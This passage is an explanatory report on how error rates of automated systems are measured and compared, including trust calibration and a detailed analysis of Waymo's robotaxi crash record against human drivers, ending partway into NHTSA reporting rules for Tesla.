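# Comparing error rates of automated systems across tasks, and how trust in automation develops

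## What an error rate measures and what trust means

Automated systems now drive taxis in cities and do office work, and they make mistakes at both. Engineers, insurers and regulators describe those mistakes with error rates. The people who use the systems decide for themselves how far to trust them, whether or not they have seen the figures. Driverless cars have the best-documented error record of any automated system that acts in public, so people often use that record to judge AI agents. These are AI models that use tools, such as a web browser or a company database, to carry out a task over several steps.

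Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports that its fleet has 0.71 injury crashes per million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel. Suppose that an automated office agent fails one task in ten. We can conclude almost nothing from these figures alone about which system is more reliable, because they count different events, against different amounts of activity, at very different levels of harm.

### Errors, exposure and severity

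An error rate is the number of errors of a stated kind divided by the exposure, the amount of activity in which those errors could have occurred. For cars, the exposure is usually miles. For agents, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest hours of task work or tool calls, and they complain that people who collect AI failures rarely record exposure. Without it, a reader can't tell whether ten failures came from a hundred attempts or a million.

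Ideally, the denominator of an error rate would be the number of chances to go wrong. Hancock, in *Are autonomous cars really safer than human drivers?*, asks whether human drivers have one collision per billion such chances or one per trillion, and notes that this is hard to tell because people barely notice when a collision could have happened but didn't. Miles driven are a substitute for that count. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, borrow a test from actuaries for such substitutes, which should be directly proportional to the expected loss and inexpensive to obtain and verify. Miles meet this test fairly well, since a car that covers the same streets twice as often should crash about twice as often. The number of tasks meets it less well, because one task may be a two-line email and the next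 a tax return.

An error rate depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. In an invented example, two office agents work for the same firm, one on short jobs and one on long ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 6 minutes | 2 hours |
| Tasks attempted | 1,000 | 100 |
| Hours worked | 100 | 200 |
| Errors | 20 | 10 |
| Errors per task | 2% | 10% |
| Errors per hour | 0.2 | 0.05 |

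Agent A is five times as reliable as agent B per task, but B is four times as reliable per hour. Both calculations are correct, and the choice between them depends on what the tasks were. If B's tasks really contain twenty times as much work as A's, hours are the fairer unit, because each of B's tasks has many more chances for error. If the two agents do the same job and B is just slower, B's hourly error rate is lower only because it takes longer, and the firm should compare them per task.

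Severity is how much harm an error does, and every error count has a severity threshold, stated or not. An injury-crash rate leaves out nearly everything a robotaxi can get wrong, such as stopping at the wrong address. "Failed one task in ten", by contrast, may cover everything from a misplaced comma to a deleted database. So the opening comparison sets only the car's worst errors beside all of the agent's errors.

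A good record on minor errors also isn't enough to show that a system avoids severe ones. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) sorted freeway crashes in five American urban areas by type. Front-to-rear collisions made up 45–53% of the crashes that police reported, but only 9–23% of the fatal ones. Cars leaving the road and cars hitting pedestrians made up a much larger share of fatal crashes. A system could therefore become excellent at avoiding common, minor collisions while remaining poor at avoiding the rarer fatal crashes.

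A human benchmark is the error rate of people doing the same activity under conditions matched as closely as the data allow. The matching matters a great deal. In the same study, human drivers on Atlanta's freeways had 2.4 injury crashes per million miles, and those on Phoenix's had 0.7. An automated car with a rate of 1.5 in Phoenix would look safer than people if someone held it against Atlanta's drivers, and about twice as dangerous against the drivers around it. The units have to match too. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and a company that counts each time one of its own vehicles crashes needs a human figure that counts vehicles as well. (The authors of both papers work at Waymo and have an obvious interest in how these benchmarks come out, though they built this set from public data so that others can repeat the work.)

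The agent fails one task in ten, but there is no benchmark to compare that rate with. A person given the same tasks might fail one in twenty, or one in four.

### What a small number of errors can show

Errors that occur independently of one another, at a constant rate, follow a Poisson distribution. If the true rate is λ and the exposure is E, the expected number of errors is λE, and the probability of seeing exactly k errors is

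P(k) = e^(−λE) × (λE)^k / k!

The standard deviation of this distribution is the square root of its mean. If 100 errors are expected, a count of 90 or 110 is therefore unsurprising, a difference of 10%, but if four are expected, a count of two or six is unsurprising, a difference of 50%. The relative precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of errors observed, so four crashes in ten million miles give an estimate with the same relative uncertainty as four crashes in ten thousand miles.

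Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100. Four observed errors give an interval of about 1.1 to 10.2 for the expected number, so the top of the range is more than nine times the bottom. A hundred errors give 81 to 122. Agent B's ten errors give roughly 5 to 18, so its true failure rate per task could well be 5% or 18% rather than the observed 10%.

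In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles cars must be driven to measure their rate of fatal accidents. To estimate a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, testers need to observe (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events. At the rate of road deaths in the United States at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, 96 deaths correspond to about 8.8 billion miles. A safer system would need even more miles to measure its rate as precisely.

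If a system has made no errors, its observed error rate is zero, but that is not a believable estimate of its true rate. Setting k to zero in the formula gives e^(−λE) as the probability of an error-free record. This probability falls to 5% when λE is about 3, and higher rates make an error-free record even less likely. This gives the rule of three: after n trials without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is 3% after 100 error-free tasks and 0.3% after 1,000.

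Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the rule to surgeons, who had begun to report series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. They credit it to the statistician Hanley but derive it slightly differently, by solving (1 − risk)^n = 0.05, and advise using the shortcut when n is above 30. It is still close at n = 20, where the rule gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%. They then applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The same arithmetic gives the best-known number in Kalra and Paddock's report, the 275 million miles that a driverless fleet would have to cover without a single death to show that it kills no more often than human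 drivers do. That number is 3 divided by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

The 3/n figure is an upper bound on the error rate, and people misuse it when they treat it as an estimate. If one agent has completed 100 tasks without an error and another has completed 1,000, their upper bounds differ tenfold, but the only certain difference is how many tasks were observed. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism in each, so the rule is a poor tool for comparing options.

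All of this assumes that errors are independent, which is often doubtful for software. Testing a system on one task worded a hundred ways is closer to running one trial than a hundred. Copies of the same model also share the same weaknesses. If one agent misses 10% of errors and a second agent checking its work also misses 10%, then 1% get past both if their misses are independent, but 10% do if they miss the same cases. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying reliabilities for that reason. The error rate may also change over time, since a new model version or a changed tool creates a statistically different system.

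Pan and colleagues fitted a Poisson model, with miles as the exposure, to 479 disengagements (moments when a test car left autonomous mode) that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. A Poisson model assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, but the variance was about twice what the model implied for Waymo and about three times for Pony AI, so the disengagements came in clumps. The plain Poisson model suggested that Waymo's disengagement rate fell by about 2% a month, with the evidence near the usual threshold for significance. When Pan and colleagues widened the error margins to allow for the clumping, they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change.

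### Expected loss and nines

Expected loss is how often errors happen multiplied by the average harm they do. If agent A's errors cost $50 each to fix and agent B's cost $400, A loses the firm 0.2 × $50 = $10 an hour and B loses it 0.05 × $400 = $20. The hourly ranking reverses again, because A makes more errors per hour but loses the firm less money.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also measure agent safety by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does. They do not average the result into their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a respectable average.

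A modest sample can also give a reasonably good estimate of how often errors occur but a very poor estimate of the expected loss. Pan and colleagues describe agent failures as heavy-tailed, with most harmless and a few disastrous. Suppose an agent's errors cost $50 each, except for one in a thousand that costs $1 million. The average error then costs about $1,050. But someone who examines 100 of the errors has a 90% chance of finding no disaster among them, and will then estimate the average at $50, too low by a factor of 21.

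Engineers often describe high reliability by counting nines. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three, and each further nine means a tenth as many failures. Rabanser and colleagues report that the United States aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, or nine nines per flight hour. Kalra and Paddock calculate that human drivers, measured by road deaths, are 99.9999989% reliable per mile, just short of eight nines.

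The number of nines in a success rate depends on the unit it is measured over. Waymo's 0.71 injury crashes per million miles come to six nines per mile, five nines per five-mile trip, and none per million miles, since the chance of driving a million miles without an injury crash is about 49%. The agent that fails one task in ten has one nine per task and a 35% chance of completing ten tasks in a row. Saying that cars have six nines and agents have one therefore compares a mile, which takes a couple of minutes in town, with a task of unstated length. It also compares injury crashes with failures of every kind.

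### Systems that people supervise

A robotaxi drives with nobody at the wheel, while a driver-assistance system steers and brakes under the watch of a person who is responsible for stepping in. AI agents can also work alone or under supervision, and Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on which way it is used. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement for a person.

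Supervision also changes what an error rate measures. If a system errs once in 100 tasks and its supervisor catches nine errors in ten, one error per 1,000 tasks gets through. A system that errs once in 1,000 tasks under a supervisor who catches nothing has the same recorded error rate. Because this rate reflects the system and supervisor together, working out the system's own error rate also requires knowing how often the supervisor stepped in and whether they needed to. How closely the supervisor watches depends partly on how much they trust the system.

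### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, supplies much of the field's vocabulary. It defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person does, whether that is letting the system act, checking its work or overriding it. Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as the risky act itself. Lee and See separate trust from reliance because reliance also depends on other factors, including workload and people's confidence in their own skill. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Surveys of whether people trust a machine therefore measure something different from logs of how often they let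 it run, and one can change without the other.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in a given situation. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and it leads to what researchers call misuse. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust that falls short of what the system can do. It leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

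Calibration is harder than it sounds because trust has to match the system's capability "in the situation at hand." Suppose an agent gets 99% of data-entry tasks right and 81% of contract summaries, and does equal numbers of each. Its average is 90%. A user who applies that average everywhere overtrusts the summaries and undertrusts the data entry. This user's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which means that trust varies with the particular function and moment. They also ask for resolution, which means that a large change in capability produces a similarly large change in trust.

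A published error rate can help people calibrate their trust in a system, but trust has other bases too. Lee and See group these bases into performance (what the system has done so far), process (whether its way of working seems suited to the job) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Error rates fall under performance. Before people have any experience of a system, they go by reputation and gossip. In Lee and See's reading of the research, trust tends to be stable when it has several of these bases and can be volatile when it has only one.

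## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

Waymo's cars had 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, but they also drove far more miles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), the company's crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. This error rate accounts for distance driven, but it doesn't compare the cars with human drivers. That comparison requires an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles on the same streets, and most disputes about Waymo's record are about that estimate.

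### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to figures it released in September, which were still its latest in late November. About 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. To compare its crash record with that of human drivers, Waymo starts with these miles and takes its crashes from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, requires from every company that runs automated cars.

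The comparison also depends on which crashes are counted. For years companies had to report even the slightest contact, while people rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. In 41% of the Waymo collisions that didn't involve a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Comparing all reported crashes would therefore include many minor collisions for Waymo but few for human drivers. Waymo focuses on crashes that injured someone, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, meaning that a police officer graded an injury as incapacitating or fatal. It counts the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car and crashes into its legally parked cars, because police databases don't count such vehicles either.

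Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road it compares, which excludes freeways, and it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Counting vehicles gives a higher rate. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes (1.9 per million miles) involving 10.5 million vehicles (3.3 per million miles).

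Comparing robotaxis with human drivers in the same county can still mislead, because some districts are more dangerous than others and robotaxis go wherever people order them. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, for an average of three. If a robotaxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving downtown, human drivers would average five with that mix of driving. Waymo adjusts for this by dividing the map into small cells and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the share of its own miles driven there. It can't do the same for time of day, because the official mileage estimates are annual averages.

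NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. The human injury-crash rate comes from police records, so correcting it means dividing by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The 32% estimate is the least certain number in the calculation. Waymo concedes that it is a national figure, that cities may differ from it, and that there is no straightforward way to put a confidence interval around it. Without the correction, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be about 74% below the human one, compared with 82% with it. Waymo makes no correction for airbag crashes or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are in those comparisons.

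### The results to June 2026

Waymo publishes each result as a percentage and as a number of crashes avoided, from which the approximate counts can be calculated. It had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.82%, which implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones.

| Crashes | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
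| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist crash | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, motorcycle crash | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

The intervals treat Waymo's crashes as a Poisson count and the human figure as exact. For three observed crashes, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing both ends by the 58 crashes expected at the human rate gives 1% and 15%, a reduction of 85% to 99%. The human figure has little sampling error because it rests on billions of miles, but the intervals don't account for the possibility that Waymo chose the wrong human figure.

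Waymo's injury-crash rate is 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. (The 0.71 quoted at the start of section 1 comes from Waymo's previous release, which covered data through March 2026.) In Los Angeles, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 67 million miles. By the rule of three, its true rate there could still be as high as 0.045 per million miles, less than a third of the human rate of 0.15.

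Waymo's cars are much better at avoiding some types of crash than others. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear collisions, where a car has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind, the figures are 169 and 88. These collisions now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The 95% reduction rests on only three serious crashes, and that count may grow. The count was also three in the March release, against about 50 expected. Over the fleet's next 51 million miles, the expected number rose by eight while the count stayed the same, perhaps partly because of reporting delays. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report that grades the injuries, and lists it as unknown until then. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved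 in a crash* reproduces a federal report of a June 2026 collision in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, in which a speeding SUV hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo's Phoenix figures imply one serious crash in both releases, so this one probably isn't in the count yet.

Counting by vehicle can also make the total jump when one crash involves two Waymos. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, Waymo says a truck going over 80 mph on a 35 mph road hit one of its cars at a traffic light and pushed it into a second Waymo. One person suffered life-threatening injuries. The crash happened in November 2026, after the cut-off, but in a later release it could add two to a count of three.

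### The insurers' count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to remove from Waymo's total the crashes that an ordinary driver would never have reported, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal crash records from all companies, dated July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often file several reports on the same crash, so the records covered only 977 incidents. The researchers excluded incidents that happened off public roads, that occurred while a person was driving, or that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. For each of the remaining 736, they read the account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to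 the police if the car had carried no costly sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79, and kept all 159, or 22% of the 736. Waymo accounted for 89 of these crashes, 64 of them in driverless operation. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company publishes comparable mileage.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. That is 68% fewer, with an interval of 60–75%. For crashes with a known injury, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, but the 81% figure is based on only 14 crashes.

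The comparison depends almost entirely on how the researchers sorted the crashes. Without sorting, the driverless Waymos had 372 crashes in 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, almost twice the human rate. If the researchers had kept only the definite cases, the rate would have been 0.5 per million, 88% below the human rate. They admit that these judgements are subjective, but they checked them against signs of police involvement in the crash reports. They found such signs in 68% of the definite cases, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the crashes they had rejected. Applying those shares to the 372 driverless crashes gives a rougher count of about 83 with some police involvement, or 1.7 per million miles, which is still 59% below the human rate.

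The results differed a good deal from city to city.

| | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

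Austin is the only city where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers, by 3% in the paper and 4% in the IIHS press release, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The difference means very little because Waymo had only two crashes there, compared with the 1.9 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 38 times that distance in Austin, and by its own count it had 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

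For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues' figure is 35%, while Waymo's figure for injury crashes is 90%. Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of crash, but much of it comes from which human drivers each team used for comparison. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two teams' human injury-crash rates nearly match once the IIHS figures get the same correction for under-reporting, at 1.96 per million miles against Waymo's 1.95 in Phoenix and 2.54 against 2.49 in Los Angeles. In San Francisco, the corrected IIHS rate is 1.87 and Waymo's is 6.71. The IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although they note that Waymo operated mostly within the city proper. Waymo weighted the human rate towards the streets its cars use.

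Waymo's choice is the better match, but it strongly affects the result. San Francisco accounts for about 553 of the 1,024 injury crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers. If the lower figure replaced Waymo's, the total would fall to about 625, and the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 71% instead of 82%. Even under this harsh test, which assumes that Waymo's cars drive all over the Bay Area, they have far fewer injury crashes than expected of human drivers.

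### Insurance claims

Insurance claims can be used to check Waymo's crash record without relying on crash reports. A liability claim is a request for money after a crash, and people can file one whether or not the police came. Claims also give some indication of blame, which crash counts don't, because people usually claim against the side they hold responsible.

Researchers led by the reinsurance company Swiss Re published a first comparison covering 3.8 million driverless miles. In Waymo's summary, its cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. The absence of injury claims over so few miles isn't strong evidence, and the second study, covering 25 million miles, did find some. Waymo's cars still had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

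Waymo employees co-wrote these studies, so they have the same authorship problem as Waymo's own figures. They are useful because they draw on a different source of data. Police records, company reports read by IIHS researchers, and claims files are subject to different errors, so all three are unlikely to exaggerate in the same direction by enough to create the whole gap.

### Deaths

Kalra and Paddock's RAND report calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo must have passed that distance in July 2026, but people have died in three crashes that involved a driverless Waymo.

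In January 2025, a Tesla driver crashed into a line of cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a 27-year-old man and his dog, according to Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026). Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck and killed the rider. The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. According to a preliminary police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, an SUV hit a man who had walked into the road, and a Waymo hit him after he fell into the opposite lane. Waymo says that he struck the left rear of its car, which had detected him and slowed to about 5 mph. None of the published accounts blames the Waymo for any of the three deaths.

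David Zipper argued in Bloomberg that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers, partly because of the fatal crashes. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a response in the magazine The Argument, accuses him of mixing two measures. He used miles driven per death for people, but miles driven per fatal crash involving its cars for Waymo. Because most fatal crashes involve several vehicles, this makes Waymo look about twice as dangerous as it should.

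The comparison can be made fairly in at least three ways. One is to count every fatal crash in which a vehicle was involved, for both human drivers and Waymo. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles away from freeways, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate Waymo would have had about six involvements by June 2026, and it had two. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the human average would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the figures favour Waymo but are not conclusive.

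Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash. He assigned Waymo a third of the Arizona death and a seventh of the San Francisco one, 0.47 in all. The Dallas crash would add a half, bringing the total to about one. At the national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused 3.4 deaths over the distance Waymo had driven to June. This comparison also seems to favor Waymo, but a single bad crash could double its total.

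The third way is to count each death against whoever caused it. Waymo's total is then zero, according to the accounts published so far. By the rule of three, the true rate after 271.3 million miles could still be as high as 1.1 deaths per 100 million, almost exactly the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Even on the count most favourable to Waymo, the fleet has only just driven far enough to support a claim that it is no worse than the average driver. Waymo makes no claim about deaths and says it hasn't driven enough to detect a difference.

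Indirect evidence also points to fewer deaths. The Argument contends that if the cars hit far fewer pedestrians, set off far fewer airbags and seriously injure far fewer people, they will very probably kill fewer people too. That doesn't follow automatically, since fatal crashes are a different mix from minor ones, but Waymo's improvement is greatest in some of the types of crash that tend to kill. It had two single-vehicle injury crashes where 72 were expected, and seven injury crashes with pedestrians where 93 were expected. The company's researchers also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Their software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A company's simulation of its own product deserves some scepticism, but it seems reasonable to expect fewer deaths.

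The serious-injury category includes deaths, so the two 2025 crashes should be among the three that Waymo counts. But Teoh and colleagues list two earlier driverless Waymo crashes that were rated serious in federal reports, and the Scottsdale collision brings the number of candidates to at least five. Police may have graded some of those injuries as less severe, in which case Waymo is right to exclude them, because the human figures also follow police grading. Including all five would make the reduction 91%, with an interval of 80–97%.

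### Who does the counting

Henry Liu, one of the experts Zipper quoted, said that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of these cars and that researchers lacked the raw data. He was mostly wrong about the data, because Waymo publishes its mileage by area, the federal report number of every crash it counts and the human-driver figures for every map cell, so anyone can redo the calculations. Timothy Lee, who regularly checks Waymo's crash classifications for his newsletter, Understanding AI, and has occasionally found mistakes, told The Argument that he could think of nothing obvious missing from the crash statistics. But he agreed that the analysis would be more credible if someone other than Waymo did it. The IIHS study provided an independent analysis six months later.

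The study by Teoh and colleagues isn't entirely independent of Waymo. They took their mileage from the company, which was the only source, and two of them have written guidance on such comparisons with Waymo researchers. The crash reports also come from Waymo. NHTSA can punish a company that hides a crash, and it acted against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, for failing to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. That case shows that a company may conceal things, and also that the concealment may come out. Injured people, police and insurers have their own records of serious crashes, so Waymo would find it hard to hide many of them. Errors in the mileage could more easily go unnoticed, but it would have to be overstated more than fivefold to account for the gap in injury crashes.

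### Which human driver

The human average includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones, and cars without modern safety equipment, so the comparison may not apply to a careful person in a new car. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to ask both how well people actually drive and how well a person could drive.

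The larger Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Against these newer vehicles, Waymo's advantage fell from 88% to 86% for property-damage claims and from 92% to 90% for injury claims, so the age of human-driven cars explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

The effects of drink and distraction are harder to remove from the human benchmark. Waymo has a model of an unimpaired driver who is always attentive to the danger, but it uses this model to test how its software responds to particular conflicts and can't derive a crash rate per mile from it. Still, to match Waymo, good drivers would need 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver, counting crashes in which somebody else hits them, such as at a red light, where being sober doesn't protect them. Careful drivers are certainly safer than average, but a fivefold advantage is a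 lot to expect, and no figures in this dispute establish how large their advantage is.

Waymo's figures and the human figures both come from places without much snow. Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that these vehicles are probably much safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only in the places where companies are allowed to run them today.

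### Empty cars

A robotaxi on its way to a pickup has no occupants who could be injured. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Someone was hurt, or it was unclear whether anyone was, in 19% of those crashes, compared with 45% of the crashes with people in the Waymo. If every car had been occupied and the 45% rate had applied to all 64 crashes, the 81% reduction in injury crashes would fall to roughly 74%.

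Airbag deployments help check whether empty cars explain Waymo's lower injury rate, because the airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Airbag crashes were down 82% compared with human drivers, the same as injury crashes. The Argument adds that pedestrians and motorcyclists suffer most of the serious injuries on city streets, so empty seats affect the injury comparison less than it might seem.

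Empty driving also adds exposure to crashes, because a robotaxi may have to cross town before picking up a rider, while someone driving their own car to work makes only the one trip. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing that 47.9% of the company's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. If that share held everywhere, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become about 1.3 per million miles with a rider, 66% below the human figure. The adjustment would be smaller in a comparison with human taxis, which also drive empty. Someone who takes a robotaxi instead of a bus may be worse off, but the comparisons above don't cover that case.

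### Remote assistance

When a Waymo car can't make sense of a situation, it contacts a human agent. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for such help in California in the same quarter, about one every 200 miles. Waymo says that these agents supply information and that an outside audit confirmed the cars are autonomous by industry standards. The help doesn't make the crash figures wrong, but it means they measure the cars and remote staff working together, which is also how the public encounters them. The figures don't show how often the cars would crash without this help, or if the fleet grew faster than the staff. The rate of help per mile was the same in the second and third quarters, so the need for it does not seem to be falling yet.

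### Freeways, and errors that end without a crash

Waymo's published comparisons cover only surface streets, because its cars have driven too little on freeways for a useful comparison. In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" to the public, as the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported. Three cars had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then suspended freeway service everywhere, for the second time that year. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 service areas, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

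AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a recall notice listing 11 construction-zone incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo pointed out that none caused a collision or injury, which is why they don't appear in its crash record. A fleet could make this error every day without affecting its injury-crash rate until a car hit a worker in a closed lane.

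Zipper complains that Waymo's cars make mistakes people wouldn't, such as driving into floodwater or through a crime scene where the police have their guns drawn. The Argument replies that what matters is how often they do so compared with how often they avoid mistakes that people make, and notes that people drive into floodwater too. That is a good reply for mistakes that end in a crash, because the crash count includes unusual mistakes that meet the severity threshold, and it is still far below the human count. A second recall, for example, concerned a Waymo that stopped for an officer directing traffic in May 2026, lost sight of the officer behind passing cars, and drove into another vehicle. If that crash met the threshold, it was counted like any other.

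Crash rates leave out mistakes that cause harm in other ways or haven't yet caused any. In the opinion piece *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, San Diego transport campaigner Hatlestad (2026) lists cars that blocked ambulances and fire crews, and a December 2025 recall of more than 3,000 vehicles after some of them passed stopped school buses. She also complains that Waymo doesn't tell the public how long its cars stall or where. Without those figures, nobody outside the company and its regulator can calculate a rate for such errors, and nobody seems to have measured how often human drivers make them.

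Human drivers also make their unusual mistakes individually, while Waymo's cars can repeat the same mistake because they share the same software. This is why three Waymos drive into the same closed road, and the recalls covered all 4,488 cars in the fleet. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has warned that stalled cars could block firefighters and ambulances in a real emergency. A crash rate averaged over 271 million ordinary miles is poor evidence of how the fleet would perform in such an emergency.

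## Tesla and the crash counts that lack comparable mileage

Researchers can compare Waymo with human drivers because Waymo publishes its mileage, which no federal rule requires. Tesla has two automated systems on American roads. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates customers' cars while the driver watches. Tesla's robotaxis carry passengers in Texas and Florida with nobody at the wheel. Tesla has released mileage for both systems, but piecemeal, and it chooses what to release. Published estimates of their crash rates range from one-ninth the human rate, for FSD, to nine times the human rate, for the robotaxis.

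### What companies must report

NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to named manufacturers and operators and divides their technology into two classes. Automated driving systems do all of the driving in at least some conditions, including prototypes with a safety driver aboard. "Level 2" systems, such as FSD, control steering and speed together but need a driver who stays engaged throughout. In either class, a crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

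Companies have five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies to crashes in which any vehicle needed towing. Companies must also report these systems' lesser crashes once a month if the damage exceeded about $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. They must therefore report a robotaxi that scrapes a bollard, but not an owner's car that does the same under FSD.

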